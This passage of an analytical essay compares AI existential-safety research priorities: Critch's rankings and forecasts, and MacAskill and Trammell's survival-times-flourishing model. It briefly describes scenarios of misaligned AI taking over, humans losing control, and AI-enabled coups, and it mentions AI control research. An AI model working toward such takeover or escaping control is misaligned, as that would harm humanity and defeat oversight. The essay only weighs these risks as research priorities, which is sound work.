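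Holtman is right about rules for how companies behave, but rules for what systems do are different. A regulator who wants lending software to treat applicants fairly has to define unfair treatment and then detect it, and a complete set of development records might not help with either. Critch's argument therefore works better for fairness than for the oversight of companies. This is a problem for his ranking, because he scores accountability research higher than fairness research, and his main hope for accountability research is that it will help with the oversight of companies. Another reader asked for worked examples of future demands that a lack of research would delay, and a few of these would make Critch's case much stronger.

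### The alignment revolution

Critch expects this demand because of a five-step forecast about what happens after alignment succeeds. In the forecast, "transformative" AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

1. Companies learn to build transformative AI that they can align with individual users. They come under pressure to sell it. Sales bring in money and information, hoarding looks antisocial, the public adapts more easily to technology it knows about, and political elites want a share.
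2. The technology therefore spreads widely. Critch calls this the *alignment revolution*.
3. Society becomes much harder to understand, unless people work very hard to keep its structure simple. They lose track of important international developments and can no longer hold the world economy to account for keeping them alive and happy.
4. Events move too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms have to hold other algorithms to account. People could instead agree to slow down, but Critch doubts that existing legal norms could stably manage such an economy.
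5. Somebody has to write the rules for these algorithms. Critch thinks today's legal norms are much better than the replacements many computer scientists naively propose, so he wants money and influence to go to the parts of computer science that best understand how hard it is to codify a society's values. He finds most of this work in and around computational social choice.

The result would be an *algorithmic social contract*, meaning whatever principles, if any, people broadly agree that algorithms should obey in relation to human society. Critch credits a 2018 paper by Iyad Rahwan with already making the case for one. For example, every household and company in a country might have an AI agent that does what its owner wants and signs contracts for it thousands of times a day. The social contract would cover things that no owner has asked for, such as how much water all the agents together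 may buy in a drought, and who gets a say in that limit.

Critch admits that computational social choice is far from supplying anything like this, and he recommends a paper by Seth Baum as a caution against treating it as a complete answer. He still thinks people should do the work themselves. He writes that leaving it to future AI systems is "a terrible idea", because people who haven't studied the questions couldn't check whether the answers were reasonable. This is a good reason to have some experts on collective decisions before powerful AI arrives, but the world may not need many, since checking an answer usually takes less work than finding it.

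The weakest step in the argument is from the forecast to the importance of the research field. In his comments on Critch's post, Christiano agreed that there would be important problems even with aligned AI, and that better institutions are among the most valuable things anyone can work on. He said people could improve the relevant institutions directly, in anticipation of AI, or researchers could make AI relatively better at the tasks that help to guide society. He thought neither looked much like computational social choice, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people for either. In the example, a lawyer who drafts emergency water rules may help the country more than a theorist who proves a result about voting.

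Sammy Martin, another commenter, thought it was too early to tell whether AI will need the same institutional improvements as everything else. He argued that experiments with today's learning agents might show that they tend to coordinate in some damaging way that a specific new regulation could prevent, and that nobody would know to ask for it without the research. Christiano agreed that it was too early, but was still surprised by how far above other areas Critch had placed computational social choice. Martin's argument supports exploratory work in a small field, but it doesn't justify scoring computational social choice 7 out of 10 and preference learning 1.

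### Accountability for companies

Critch bases his score of 8 for accountability on an analogy between AI systems and the companies that make them, both of which are black boxes to outsiders. When he wrote, a company could develop almost any algorithm in a private laboratory, including a misaligned superintelligence or a powerful tool for controlling people's behaviour, without breaking a publicly mandated rule. Pharmaceutical companies, by contrast, need authorisation to develop viruses, and they must follow standard safety protocols and let third parties audit them. Society wouldn't accept a drug company making up its own rules and promising not to release anything, and Critch thinks it should eventually stop accepting this from technology companies.

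Many researchers already dislike relying on AI systems that nobody can explain. Critch hopes that those who spend their careers defining accountability for systems will come to expect it of their employers too, though he calls this hope optimistic. Even if they don't, he expects the methods from this research to be useful in an economy with many AI services, where they could help detect harm that no single system causes, such as pollution or extreme consumption of resources.

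He praises the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, for a similar reason. He knows the law is far from perfect, but it settled whether governments would regulate companies' use of data at all, so later governments only have to improve it. But he thinks rules on data won't be enough, because AlphaZero, a DeepMind program trained without data from human games, reached superhuman strength through computing power alone. Society may therefore also need rules for private computing.

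In comments on Critch's post, Filan objected that many demands for accountability are unjust and do little for existential safety. A company that has captured its regulator can get rules that are lenient on itself and strict on newcomers. Officials who know little about an activity may regulate it badly, and may not care about its legitimate uses. His examples were abortion laws in conservative American states and gun laws in liberal ones, and he thought most people would agree about at least one. He also objected to treating the GDPR as humanity's first control over technology companies, since company boards were already accountable to some people for some things. The EU is accountable to different people for different things, so what matters is whether the new arrangement is better.

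Filan conceded that letting more people make demands of AI companies would probably help existential safety, since nearly everybody values survival and outsiders may be less biased than employees about how dangerous a company's technology is. But he considered the structure of the arrangement more important than the number of people in it.

Critch replied that he values the GDPR as a first step for governments. After restricting access to personal data, they could restrict what systems do with it, for example by forbidding significant deception or manipulation. He defended fairness research similarly, arguing that people fight less when things are fairer, which makes everyone safer, even if researchers haven't found the best definition of fairness. But he agreed with Filan that researchers should work on demands that are legitimate, and should not assume that demands for accountability usually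 are.

That concession ought to affect the scores. Critch marks agent foundations and multi-agent learning down because people could misuse the results, and his helpfulness scores are supposed to allow for misuse in every area. Yet he describes no harmful uses of accountability research. A method for tracing a decision to the person responsible could help a court, but it could also help a dictatorship find the official who let a dissident go. If a third of the demands researchers help enforce are bad, 8 out of 10 looks too generous for accountability. It could still rank well above preference learning after a large deduction.

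### Where one area ends and another begins

People often count interpretability as alignment work, and Critch labels it single/single, but he ranks it level with accountability at the top of his list. He argues that it helps developers avoid misjudging their own systems and lets others hold developers to account, perhaps before a system has done any harm. He thinks its most important use may turn out to be helping institutions understand one another, which could become difficult when they rely heavily on AI. Competing companies or countries will find it easier to sign and keep agreements if each can see what the other's systems are doing. He cites work in game theory on how players cooperate when they are partly transparent to one another.

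Critch ranks alignment near the top or at the bottom depending on what the word includes. If it includes preference learning (scored 1), robustness (1) and interpretability (8), the average is a little over 3. But a student choosing where in alignment to work should go by interpretability's 8 rather than the average.

The boundaries between his other areas matter just as much, because a project on learning what people want can fall under a heading that scores 1, 4 or 6. His examples of good work in human-robot interaction, which scores 6, include a paper on learning people's preferences for how a robot should handle objects and one on *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a robot helps a person while working out what the person wants. Under side effects, which scores 4, he lists a paper on inferring preferences from the state of a room and notes that it is about preference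 inference. Martin found a similar case in Critch's favourite kind of multi-agent learning, which gets separately trained agents to cooperate. He asked whether doing this with a voting mechanism wouldn't count as computational social choice, which would raise the same experiment's score from 2 to 7.

Others define alignment much more broadly. *Aligning what?*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, covers attempts to align AI-assisted institutions, markets and cultures as well as individual systems, and estimates that 5 to 10 full-time researchers work on this. Much of what Critch wants to rank above alignment would count as alignment in that catalogue.

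ARCHES, which Critch wrote with Krueger five months before the scores, divides the subject more finely. Critch and Krueger state that they don't argue for any particular priority among their 29 research directions. Within each combination of people and systems, they sort the directions by whether the research helps people understand a system, instruct it or control it. Preference learning belongs under instruction, and methods for shutting a system down safely belong under control. Twelve of the directions are single/single and only nine involve more than one stakeholder, so readers couldn't have inferred Critch's later scores from the number of directions in each category.

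The report gives some of the reasoning behind them. Critch and Krueger define *prepotent* AI as AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that no group of people could stop. A single superintelligent machine could be prepotent, but so could many ordinary systems together, in which case aligning one system would not make the world safe. They also give three reasons for letting diverse groups oversee AI jointly: teams would have less incentive to race one another, a single group's willingness to take risks would matter less, and somebody would be more likely to build systems whose main purpose is existential safety.

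For every direction, Critch and Krueger also discuss how the research could backfire. That discussion is probably more useful to someone choosing a project than a single score for a whole field. Preference learning, for example, can serve an advertiser or a hospital, and a researcher often has some influence over which one it serves.

### What he meant by "unhelpful"

Critch later said that he was disputing the value of alignment work on the margin, not telling people to stop doing it, as several readers had thought. In his view, nearly everyone worried about existential risk was going into alignment and almost nobody into cooperation among many people and systems, and he wanted the next few researchers to know they had a choice. He wondered whether he should simply have encouraged people to work on both.

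Christiano thought the misunderstanding was partly Critch's fault. Critch had also written that additional deep-thinking researchers shouldn't devote themselves to making alignment easier, which sounds a lot like telling them not to work on it. "Generally unhelpful" is also a stronger claim than "less helpful at the moment". If alignment is merely crowded, it should regain its place once enough people have moved to other areas, but if the work doesn't help, or does harm by bringing deployment forward, it should stay at the bottom however few people do it. Critch's clarification supports the milder claim, but he gave preference learning 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, which he kept separate from neglect.

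Shah came to think that the marginal comparison wasn't very important to settle. Critch warmly agreed that a person's own interests probably matter more than this comparison when they choose a topic. An enthusiastic alignment researcher could easily do more good than a bored specialist in voting rules. This advice is less useful to funders, who choose among many people with different interests.

### His priorities in 2024

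In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch thought developers would probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the work people do, before the end of 2029. He gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first such systems and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% chance that humanity would survive this stage but gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out anyway, most likely by 2050. That left a 15% chance of survival.

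Critch calls the slower process *industrial dehumanization*, in which companies automate one industry after another until the economy can run without people as workers or customers. Pollution, exhausted resources or war then drive humanity extinct. Critch doesn't think obedient AI would prevent this, because some of the people giving the orders wouldn't mind. He expects between 1% and 10% of humanity to tolerate the replacement of people by machines, and to gain power as it proceeds.

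Critch's figures fit the formula $P = ag$ from the discussion of necessary work, where $a$ is the chance of surviving the first AGI systems and $g$ is the chance of surviving what follows. Since $a$ is 0.65 and $ag$ is 0.15, $g$ is about 0.23. Adding one percentage point to $g$ raises the chance of survival by 0.65 points, while adding one to $a$ raises it by 0.23. Removing all risk of early loss of control would raise the chance of survival from 15% to 23%, if $g$ stayed the same. Removing the slower risk would raise it to 65%. Critch also considers the slower risk more neglected, though he spent a day or a day and a half each week on the problem of control. Even for that problem, the remedy he emphasised was regulation that prohibits fully automated AI research, not better alignment.

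By this time he had moved from computer science to business. He wanted to preserve industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful companies would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive. His own company collects patients' medical records, researches their questions and helps them prepare for appointments. He wrote that he would find this work rewarding even if humanity failed to save itself, because he cares about healthcare for its own sake. Beneficial use, which he and Krueger had set aside in 2020, now influenced his choice of work.

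Readers of the Alignment Forum version, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, were sceptical. One asked how people could keep the rules favourable to themselves without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that keeping that power was the whole aim. Another reader argued that the people who hold most of the world's power would strongly oppose human extinction. The reader thought it would be harder to convince them that it was coming and get them to agree on a response, and that AI could help with both.

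That is a serious problem for the 50% estimate. Critch's evidence that people would tolerate their own replacement comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI. He concluded from them that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction in the service of other goals. Those colleagues are not typical of the voters, shareholders and generals who would also have to accept replacement. If the estimate were 10% instead of 50%, with the 35% unchanged, $g$ would be about 0.85. A point of progress on $a$ would then be worth more than a point on $g$, and the ranking would depend on which point was easier to gain.

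## The case for improving the futures in which humanity survives

Critch treated survival as the goal in his 2024 figures. But humanity could survive under a permanent worldwide police state, or in a comfortable society that depends on the labour of billions of suffering digital minds (AI systems that have experiences). If most of the futures in which humanity survives are much worse than they could have been, research that improves them might be worth more than research that makes survival more likely.

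The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell built a model for this comparison in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), the technical part of a series of essays called *Better Futures* from the research organisation Forethought. They divide the value of the future into two factors. *Surviving* (S) is the chance that this century brings no near-total loss of future value. *Flourishing* (F) is the expected value of the future if no such loss happens, as a share of the best feasible future. Then

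$$\text{value of the future} \approx S \times F.$$

### Deriving the model

1. Let value be the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. If all such life dies out, the value is 0. The best feasible future has a value of 1.
2. Treat total value as the value of the period up to 2100 plus the value of everything afterwards. Longtermists think that the second part matters far more, so the model compares actions by that part alone.
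3. Split the second part by whether civilisation survives this century. If it doesn't, the value is about 0, and that branch drops out.
4. Civilisation could also survive this century and end in a later one. If nearly all value lies in the very distant future, that branch is worth about 0 too. What remains is the chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the later ones (the next billion years, say), times the value of a future that survives both.
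5. Assume that nobody today can affect the chance of surviving later centuries. That factor is then the same for every action, so it can't change any comparison. Dropping it leaves S × F.

Step 2 is a drawback for a ranking that counts beneficial use, because the model then covers the quality of the long-run future but leaves out what AI could do for people alive today. A cancer treatment that AI discovers in 2040, for example, counts only through its effects after 2100.

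Step 5 isn't strictly true, as the *Supplement* acknowledges in its footnotes. MacAskill and Trammell think a more realistic assumption would favour work on F, partly because a world that narrowly avoids one catastrophe is probably more likely to suffer another.

The model also needs a definition of "near-total loss". A future run by misaligned AI would rarely be worth exactly nothing, so a threshold of exactly zero would exclude most of the disasters that people worry about. MacAskill and Trammell define the *best feasible future* as the one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's probability distribution over the future's value, so the person sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of something better. They call a future *near-zero* if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A permanent dictatorship worth 0.05% of the best feasible future therefore counts as a failure to survive, even if billions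 of people live in it, while one worth 0.5% counts as survival with very poor flourishing.

They also assume that F is positive. If the average surviving future contained more suffering than happiness, raising S would do harm. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* gives arguments on both sides and concludes that the less good people expect the future to be, the more they should shift from preventing extinction to improving the future's quality. Preventing suffering on an astronomical scale counts as work on F. In a footnote to Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill gives bads like suffering 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods like happiness. He still suspects that pursuing very good futures is usually the higher priority, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate or accidental torment.

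### Bostrom's rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simpler rule, *maxipok*: maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In the model, someone who follows this rule tries to raise S and ignores F.

Suppose that governments could end a dangerous AI race by giving one ruler control of the technology, and that this would raise S from 80% to 84% but lower F from 10% to 9%. Under Bostrom's rule, governments should accept the deal. Under the model, they should not, because the value of the future would fall from 8% of the best feasible future to about 7.6%.

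The rule works well if all surviving futures are about equally good, or if nobody can influence how good they are. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the *Better Futures* essays with MacAskill, made a similar point in the April 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. He described Bostrom's rule as a shortcut for finding the action with the highest expected value, so its usefulness depends on how good an approximation it is. He saw "aim for truly great futures" as a shortcut too, and agreed that it could go wrong. For example, somebody who cared only about reaching a great future might centralise power and hope that whoever held it chose well.

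### The numbers 8, 36 and 9,801

In MacAskill and Trammell's main example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Adding one percentage point to S raises this to 8.1%. Adding one point to F raises it to 8.8%, a gain 8 times as large.

They prefer to compare proportional reductions in each factor's shortfall from 100%, because scale works this way in Cotton-Barratt's formula. S falls short by 20 points, so cutting its shortfall by 1% adds 0.2 points, which is worth 0.02% of the best feasible future. F falls short by 90 points, so cutting its shortfall by 1% adds 0.9 points, which is worth 0.72%. The second gain is 36 times the first.

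The same ratio holds for complete solutions. MacAskill (2025) calculates in *Introducing Better Futures* that removing every risk to survival would add 2% of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

The change from 8 to 36 comes from assuming that a given effort removes the same fraction of a shortfall whether the shortfall is large or small, not from new information about the world. If improving F by 0.9 points is much harder than improving S by 0.2 points, that difference has to be counted later as lower tractability.

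MacAskill and Trammell put the ratio anywhere from 1.9 to 9,801. Some algebra shows why the range is so wide:

$$\frac{\text{gain from cutting the shortfall in } F \text{ by } 1\%}{\text{gain from cutting the shortfall in } S \text{ by } 1\%} = \frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)} = \frac{S/(1-S)}{F/(1-F)}$$

This is a ratio of odds, and odds change quickly near 0% and 100%. An S of 95% gives odds of 19 to 1, and an S of 99% gives 99 to 1. At the top of the range, S is close to 100% and F is close to 0%, so the two effects multiply.

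| S | F | One point of F against one point of S | 1% of F's shortfall against 1% of S's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

The ratio drops below 1, meaning that improving survival has the greater scale, when F is larger than S. Critch's 2024 estimates imply a 15% chance of survival. With S at 15%, the ratio is only about 1.6 if F is 10%, and it falls below 1 if F is 20%. So people who are optimistic about survival have the strongest reason to work on flourishing, and someone as worried as Critch has much less reason to.

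MacAskill and Trammell lean toward the high end and settle on a ratio of about 100. The footnotes to *Introducing Better Futures* add that the expected ratio may be larger than the median one, because extreme cases pull the average up. However, a funder who maximises expected value should average the gains before dividing, because averaging the ratios is misleading. Suppose that the funder gives equal credence to the three rows that form MacAskill and Trammell's range (65% and 50%, 95% and 5%, 99% and 1%). Cutting F's shortfall by 1% adds 0.74% of the best feasible value on average, and the same cut to S's shortfall adds 0.06%, so the ratio is about 12. Averaging the three ratios instead gives about 3,400. Almost all of the expected value of survival work comes from the first row, where survival is least certain and the future is most valuable if humanity survives.

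### Why F might be low

The model needs an argument that futures in which humanity survives will usually be far worse than the best possible future. MacAskill discussed one during the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025). The topic was whether, on the margin, reducing the chance of extinction is better than increasing the value of the futures in which "we" survive. As part of the week, Tremlett (2025) hosted a written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*.

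If value rises in proportion to the resources that a civilisation uses well, civilisation could lose most of the possible value either by settling only a few of the stars within reach or by settling many and using them badly. In MacAskill's test case, Common-sense Eutopia, a huge population lives very well in the solar system, with no war, a restored Earth and complete scientific knowledge, until the Sun leaves its red giant phase in about five billion years. Civilisation could reach roughly 10²² stars, so on the proportional view this society achieves less than one part in 10²² of what was possible.

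MacAskill found that hard to believe. He also didn't want to swap Common-sense Eutopia for a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a society 20 times the size, even though the gamble has twice the expected value on the proportional view. The alternative is that value has an upper limit. He thought that if the limit is based on common sense, Common-sense Eutopia is probably more than halfway to it. But he considered such views "really problematic" too, and said he had no positive view he was excited about.

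This disagreement greatly affects the ratio. If value has a low ceiling and F is 60%, with S still at 80%, the ratio falls from 36 to 2.7. Flourishing would still have the greater scale, but a small disadvantage in tractability would cancel that advantage.

The proportional view also makes the word "survival" misleading. If the best feasible future covers even a modest share of those stars, a permanent Common-sense Eutopia falls far below the 0.1% cut-off and would count as an existential catastrophe in the model. In the 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread*, Moorhouse warned against reading low percentages as bleak, since a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could be vastly better than the present. He is right, but such a future can still fall below the cut-off, so anyone who accepts the proportional view and thinks humanity may well stay in the solar system permanently should put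 S much lower than 80%.

### Which worlds need saving

MacAskill and Trammell take a second argument about scale from Trammell's 2018 post *Which World Gets Saved*. Somebody who prevents a catastrophe learns that the world was the sort that comes close to destroying itself.

In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%. The badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. Before anyone learns anything, the average risk is 20% and the average F is 10%. Now suppose that a catastrophe would have happened if somebody hadn't stopped it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this world is badly run is

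$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.38}{0.5 \times 0.38 + 0.5 \times 0.02} = 0.95.$$

Expected F in the rescued world is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it seemed. MacAskill and Trammell see no similar reason to expect low survival in worlds where somebody has raised F.

The size of this effect depends on how much the two worlds differ. If the well-run world had a 15% risk and an F of 12%, and the badly run one a 25% risk and an F of 8%, expected F after a rescue would fall only from 10% to 9.5%. The argument is also stronger for wars and engineered pandemics than for alignment. A careless society is more likely to release a pathogen. But if alignment is dangerous mainly because the technical problem is hard, a well-run world could also need saving, so its rescue would be weak evidence about the quality of its institutions.

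MacAskill and Trammell give a counterexample to their own argument. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get from a given amount of computation. If they could get a lot, AI might improve very suddenly, which makes a takeover more likely, but a civilisation could also create more value with its computers. Worlds rescued from AI takeover would then be better than average. MacAskill and Trammell think their original argument is stronger, but they call that judgement debatable.

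Survival work may also matter less because other animals or aliens might take humanity's place. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that other animals would eventually build a civilisation if only *Homo sapiens* died out, and they see about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if humanity's descendants didn't. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, disagreed about the animals in Tremlett's symposium. He found it plausible that evolution rarely produces cumulative technological culture, in which case a pandemic that killed every human would probably end intelligent life on Earth for good. Neither possibility does much to weaken the case for preventing an AI takeover, because the AI could spread through space itself and keep both animals and aliens out.

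### How neglected the work is

MacAskill and Trammell's rough "guesstimate" is that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, measured by quality-adjusted money and labour. *The case for trying to make good futures better* estimates that about ten people work specifically on reaching a near-best future, though it adds that others, such as campaigners for justice, may help without having that aim.

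MacAskill and Trammell also expect the gap to last, because people don't want to die and hardly anyone has a comparable desire to see distant galaxies put to their best use. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million when it decides how much to spend on safety. By that standard, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend this much, but they think some of the demand will appear as the dangers become obvious.

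Other symposium participants disliked the dollar figure. Christopher Clay doubted that it reflects public sentiment, and Tremlett pointed out that officials use it for much smaller trade-offs. He added that the government would spend far more than $10 million per person to free hostages. The $1 trillion is therefore not a serious forecast, but the claim that people care more about their own deaths than about galaxies doesn't depend on it.

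Tyler John, a philanthropic adviser, took the more cynical view that attempts to change humanity's long-run direction are power grabs on behalf of particular values. Since powerful people are always fighting for power, such attempts may face plenty of competition. But few of these people care about the far future, so he thought the most neglected changes would be those that reallocate power only later.

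Some problems in this field are much more neglected than others. Many people work against autocracy, but MacAskill and Trammell say very few work on preventing military coups that rely on AI, which may be the most useful thing to work on. This is a good reason to work on preventing such coups rather than on autocracy in general, but a weaker reason to prioritize flourishing over survival, because some survival problems are neglected too.

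### The research it favours

MacAskill and Trammell's approach leads to a different list of research areas from Critch's, with some overlap:

- *AI-enabled autocracy.* AI systems that did the work of soldiers and officials could let a few people seize a country. In 2026 Forethought published work by Stefan Torges on single points of failure in military AI command.
- *Collective decision-making.* One contributor to the EA Forum debate wanted somebody to build a "bargain solver", a method by which an AI system serving a group could find the plan that gives every member as much as possible of what they care about most. This is close to the computational social choice that Critch scored highly.
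- *AI values.* Developers have to decide what to align AI with as well as how to align it. MacAskill and Trammell want a target that would still lead to a good future if people lost control, and that would keep society's options open if they didn't.
- *AI rights.* If AI systems can be conscious, most of the minds in the future may be digital. The laws that settle whether anyone may own, copy or delete them could then account for a large part of F.
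- *Space governance.* Somebody will have to decide who may claim resources beyond Earth, and how. Moorhouse and two colleagues wrote for Forethought in 2026 about whether the first to arrive could lock everyone else out.

They also favour AI tools that help people to reason and make decisions.

Many of these problems concern technology that doesn't exist yet. MacAskill and Trammell suggest starting with "baby" versions of them, just as alignment researchers practise on current models in the hope of later aligning superintelligent ones. Rules for asteroid mining could set precedents for allocating other solar systems, and choosing values for today's chatbots is a small version of choosing them for much more powerful systems.

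### Whether anyone can do it

MacAskill and Trammell write that if their case fails, it probably fails on tractability. They argue that people may oppose improvements that go against their interests, such as rights for AI systems they would like to use for free labour. A foundation can stockpile masks or fund alignment research on its own, but AI rights and space law need legislation and perhaps treaties. Some problems arise late, when AI systems may be able to do most of the research, so early human work could prove irrelevant. New fields also take years to produce results, which is why they think this work looks better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.

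During the debate week, Manheim (2025) made a more pessimistic case in *But is increasing the value of futures tractable*. He argued that researchers already know the likely causes of extinction and at least some ways to avoid them, the most obvious being not to create those causes. By contrast, he argued, the possible futures after survival are open-ended, and hardly anyone has explored them. Society is so complex that the same intervention may help in many of these futures and do harm in many others, and nobody knows how likely each one is. He also saw little historical evidence that people can steer civilisation over thousands of years.

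A commenter replied with a list of people who improved the future on purpose, including those who abolished slavery, won the vote for women and banned poison gas. Most of them worked for specific changes in the laws and customs of their own time. These examples show that deliberate reform is possible and can last for generations, but not that it lasts for the billions of years over which the model counts value. The commenter also struggled to see how anything but concrete reform in the present could work.

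Mogensen raised this problem of duration in Tremlett's symposium. Extinction is permanent, while later generations can reverse a change in values or institutions. He asked MacAskill whether the case for better futures therefore depends on *lock-in*, an event that fixes some feature of society more or less for good. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. He said it could happen if AI systems enforced a constitution indefinitely or kept a ruler alive, or if settlers took star systems that are much easier to defend than to conquer. He thought most other lasting influence was indirect, as when a decision on AI rights today affects a later decision that locks something in. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in, though he hadn't thought about it much.

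MacAskill's answer narrows his case. In the model, a reform is worth a great deal if it comes shortly before a lock-in and much less if later generations can undo it. Researchers should therefore prioritize questions that will soon have permanent answers, such as who commands military AI, over general efforts to improve people's values.

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, thought there wouldn't be time for any of this. He estimated about a 90% chance that misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century unless a moratorium is enforced. If he is right, F hardly matters until somebody raises S.

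MacAskill and Trammell argue, more optimistically, that tractability rarely varies as much as scale or neglectedness. Suppose that doubling the resources on a typical problem solves 10% of it. On a problem a tenth as tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so 10% progress takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. On a problem ten times as tractable, a single doubling solves nearly all of it, so such problems seldom stay unsolved. Work on AI takeover also once looked hopeless to both of them. Around 2015 there was almost nowhere to donate or apply for a job, but by 2025 there were dozens of organisations. This growth shows that a field can become able to absorb people and money, but it is weaker evidence that the field can solve its problem, which AI safety hasn't yet done.

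In the 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread*, one participant said that AI might speed up science and persuasion long before it is good at philosophy or long-term strategy, because philosophy and strategy have little training data and no quick way to check an answer. Society would then make its most important choices based on bad but convincing advice. Another participant replied that AI systems had been pretty good at these skills so far. If the first participant is right, people can't rely on AI to take over research on what to aim for soon, so human research on it is more valuable now than MacAskill and Trammell's worry about irrelevance suggests.

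Their final guess is that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, which roughly cancels its advantage in neglectedness. That leaves the factor of 100 for scale, so work on flourishing should be about 100 times as valuable. Yet they conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark", and MacAskill says he isn't confident of more because of tractability. This caution is sensible, because the least favourable end of each of their ranges makes work on flourishing only about 0.2 times as valuable (1.9 × 10 ÷ 100), while the most favourable makes it about 98,000 times as valuable.

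They also admit that it's often hard to contribute because the field is so undeveloped, and that many people would do best to build up skills or savings first. A student looking for a thesis topic next month could therefore agree with the whole argument and still choose alignment.

### Human extinction and total extinction

In the debate week, "extinction" meant the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. MacAskill called this *total extinction* and distinguished it from *human extinction*, in which humanity and its descendants die out but AI or another species may carry on a civilisation. If AI systems killed everyone and then built cities across the galaxy, that would be human extinction but not total extinction. Preventing that outcome would count as increasing the value of the futures in which "we" survive.

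He expected this to confuse people, since most alignment research would fall on the side of the debate where few would expect it. He suggested four goals instead: ensuring that Earth-originating intelligence has a future, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human-controlled futures more likely. Tremlett said he hadn't meant to count a world of non-conscious machines as survival. The participants therefore voted on a question they understood in different ways.

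Their estimates of the risk varied accordingly. Moorhouse put total extinction this century at much less than 1%, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill gave 1% to 5% for reaching a point of no return. Colbourn reached 90% by assuming that an AI that took over would be neither alive nor morally important, but MacAskill was at least 80% confident that many of the AI systems would be conscious if AI took over.

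The *Supplement* avoids part of the confusion by drawing the line at near-zero value. A takeover counts against S if it leaves a future worth less than 0.1% of the best, and against F if the AI systems build something better than that. The *Supplement* concedes in footnotes that this is unintuitive and that some human coups fall on each side of the line.

Changing the definition of survival can change the headline ratio without changing any fact. Suppose S is 80%, F is 10%, and most of the 20% risk comes from AI takeovers that leave almost nothing of value. If only total extinction counts as failing to survive, and its probability is 3%, then S rises to 97% and F falls to about 8.2%, because F now includes the takeovers. The future is still worth 8% of the best feasible one, but the ratio rises from 36 to 360. Alignment research is equally useful under both definitions, but under the second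 it counts as work on flourishing. The ratio is therefore less informative for anyone choosing between alignment and AI rights than an estimate of what each project would do.

### Projects that raise both

Few projects affect S or F alone. When someone at the symposium asked what people would do differently if they changed their minds about the debate, a participant called OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples. A slower, more careful transition to superintelligence makes extinction less likely, but also a coup or the mistreatment of digital minds. He did find that if flourishing matters more, research on digital sentience looks more valuable, while work on asteroids, supervolcanoes and *AI control*, which tries to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned, looks less valuable.

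Another contributor to the EA Forum debate went further and argued that these mixed projects probably do more for the quality of the future than projects that aim at quality alone. This weakens the case for treating better futures as a separate field, but the model can handle such projects. For small changes,

$$\Delta(\text{value}) \approx F \times \Delta S + S \times \Delta F.$$

Suppose two countries sign a treaty to inspect each other's largest AI projects, and it raises S by one percentage point and F by a quarter of a point. If S starts at 80% and F at 10%, the gain in S is worth 0.1% of the best feasible future and the gain in F is worth 0.2%. A funder who counted only the treaty's effect on survival would miss two-thirds of its value.

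## The case for research on beneficial uses and on tools for coordination

Before two countries could sign such a treaty, they would have to agree on terms and find a way for inspectors to check compliance without exposing secrets. AI might help with both. Some researchers think far more people should be building systems for this work. Others would rather design AI that makes its users' lives go better, or help hospitals and governments use existing AI well. All of them doubt that the benefits of AI will arrive without deliberate effort.

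### Benefits that the market delivers late or not at all

Companies have good reason to make good translation apps because the people who benefit from them pay for them. The market works less well when most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect private companies to spend too little on open government data and on teaching people to use AI, because everyone can benefit from these without paying for them.

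Other benefits depend on how many people take part. In an invented example, ten hospitals could share an AI system that detects outbreaks of drug-resistant infections. Each hospital that joins pays 3 to connect its patient records. The system needs records from at least eight hospitals to distinguish an outbreak from a chance cluster of cases. If it has them, it publishes warnings worth 5 to each of the ten hospitals, including any that didn't join.

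| Other hospitals that join | This hospital's result if it joins | Its result if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | −3 | 0 |
| Exactly 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 2 | 5 |

If nobody has joined, a hospital that joins alone loses 3, so nobody wants to go first. This outcome is stable. Exactly eight members is stable too. A member that left would save 3 but lose warnings worth 5, and an outsider that joined would pay 3 for warnings it already gets. The total gain with eight members is

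$$10 \times 5 - 8 \times 3 = 26.$$

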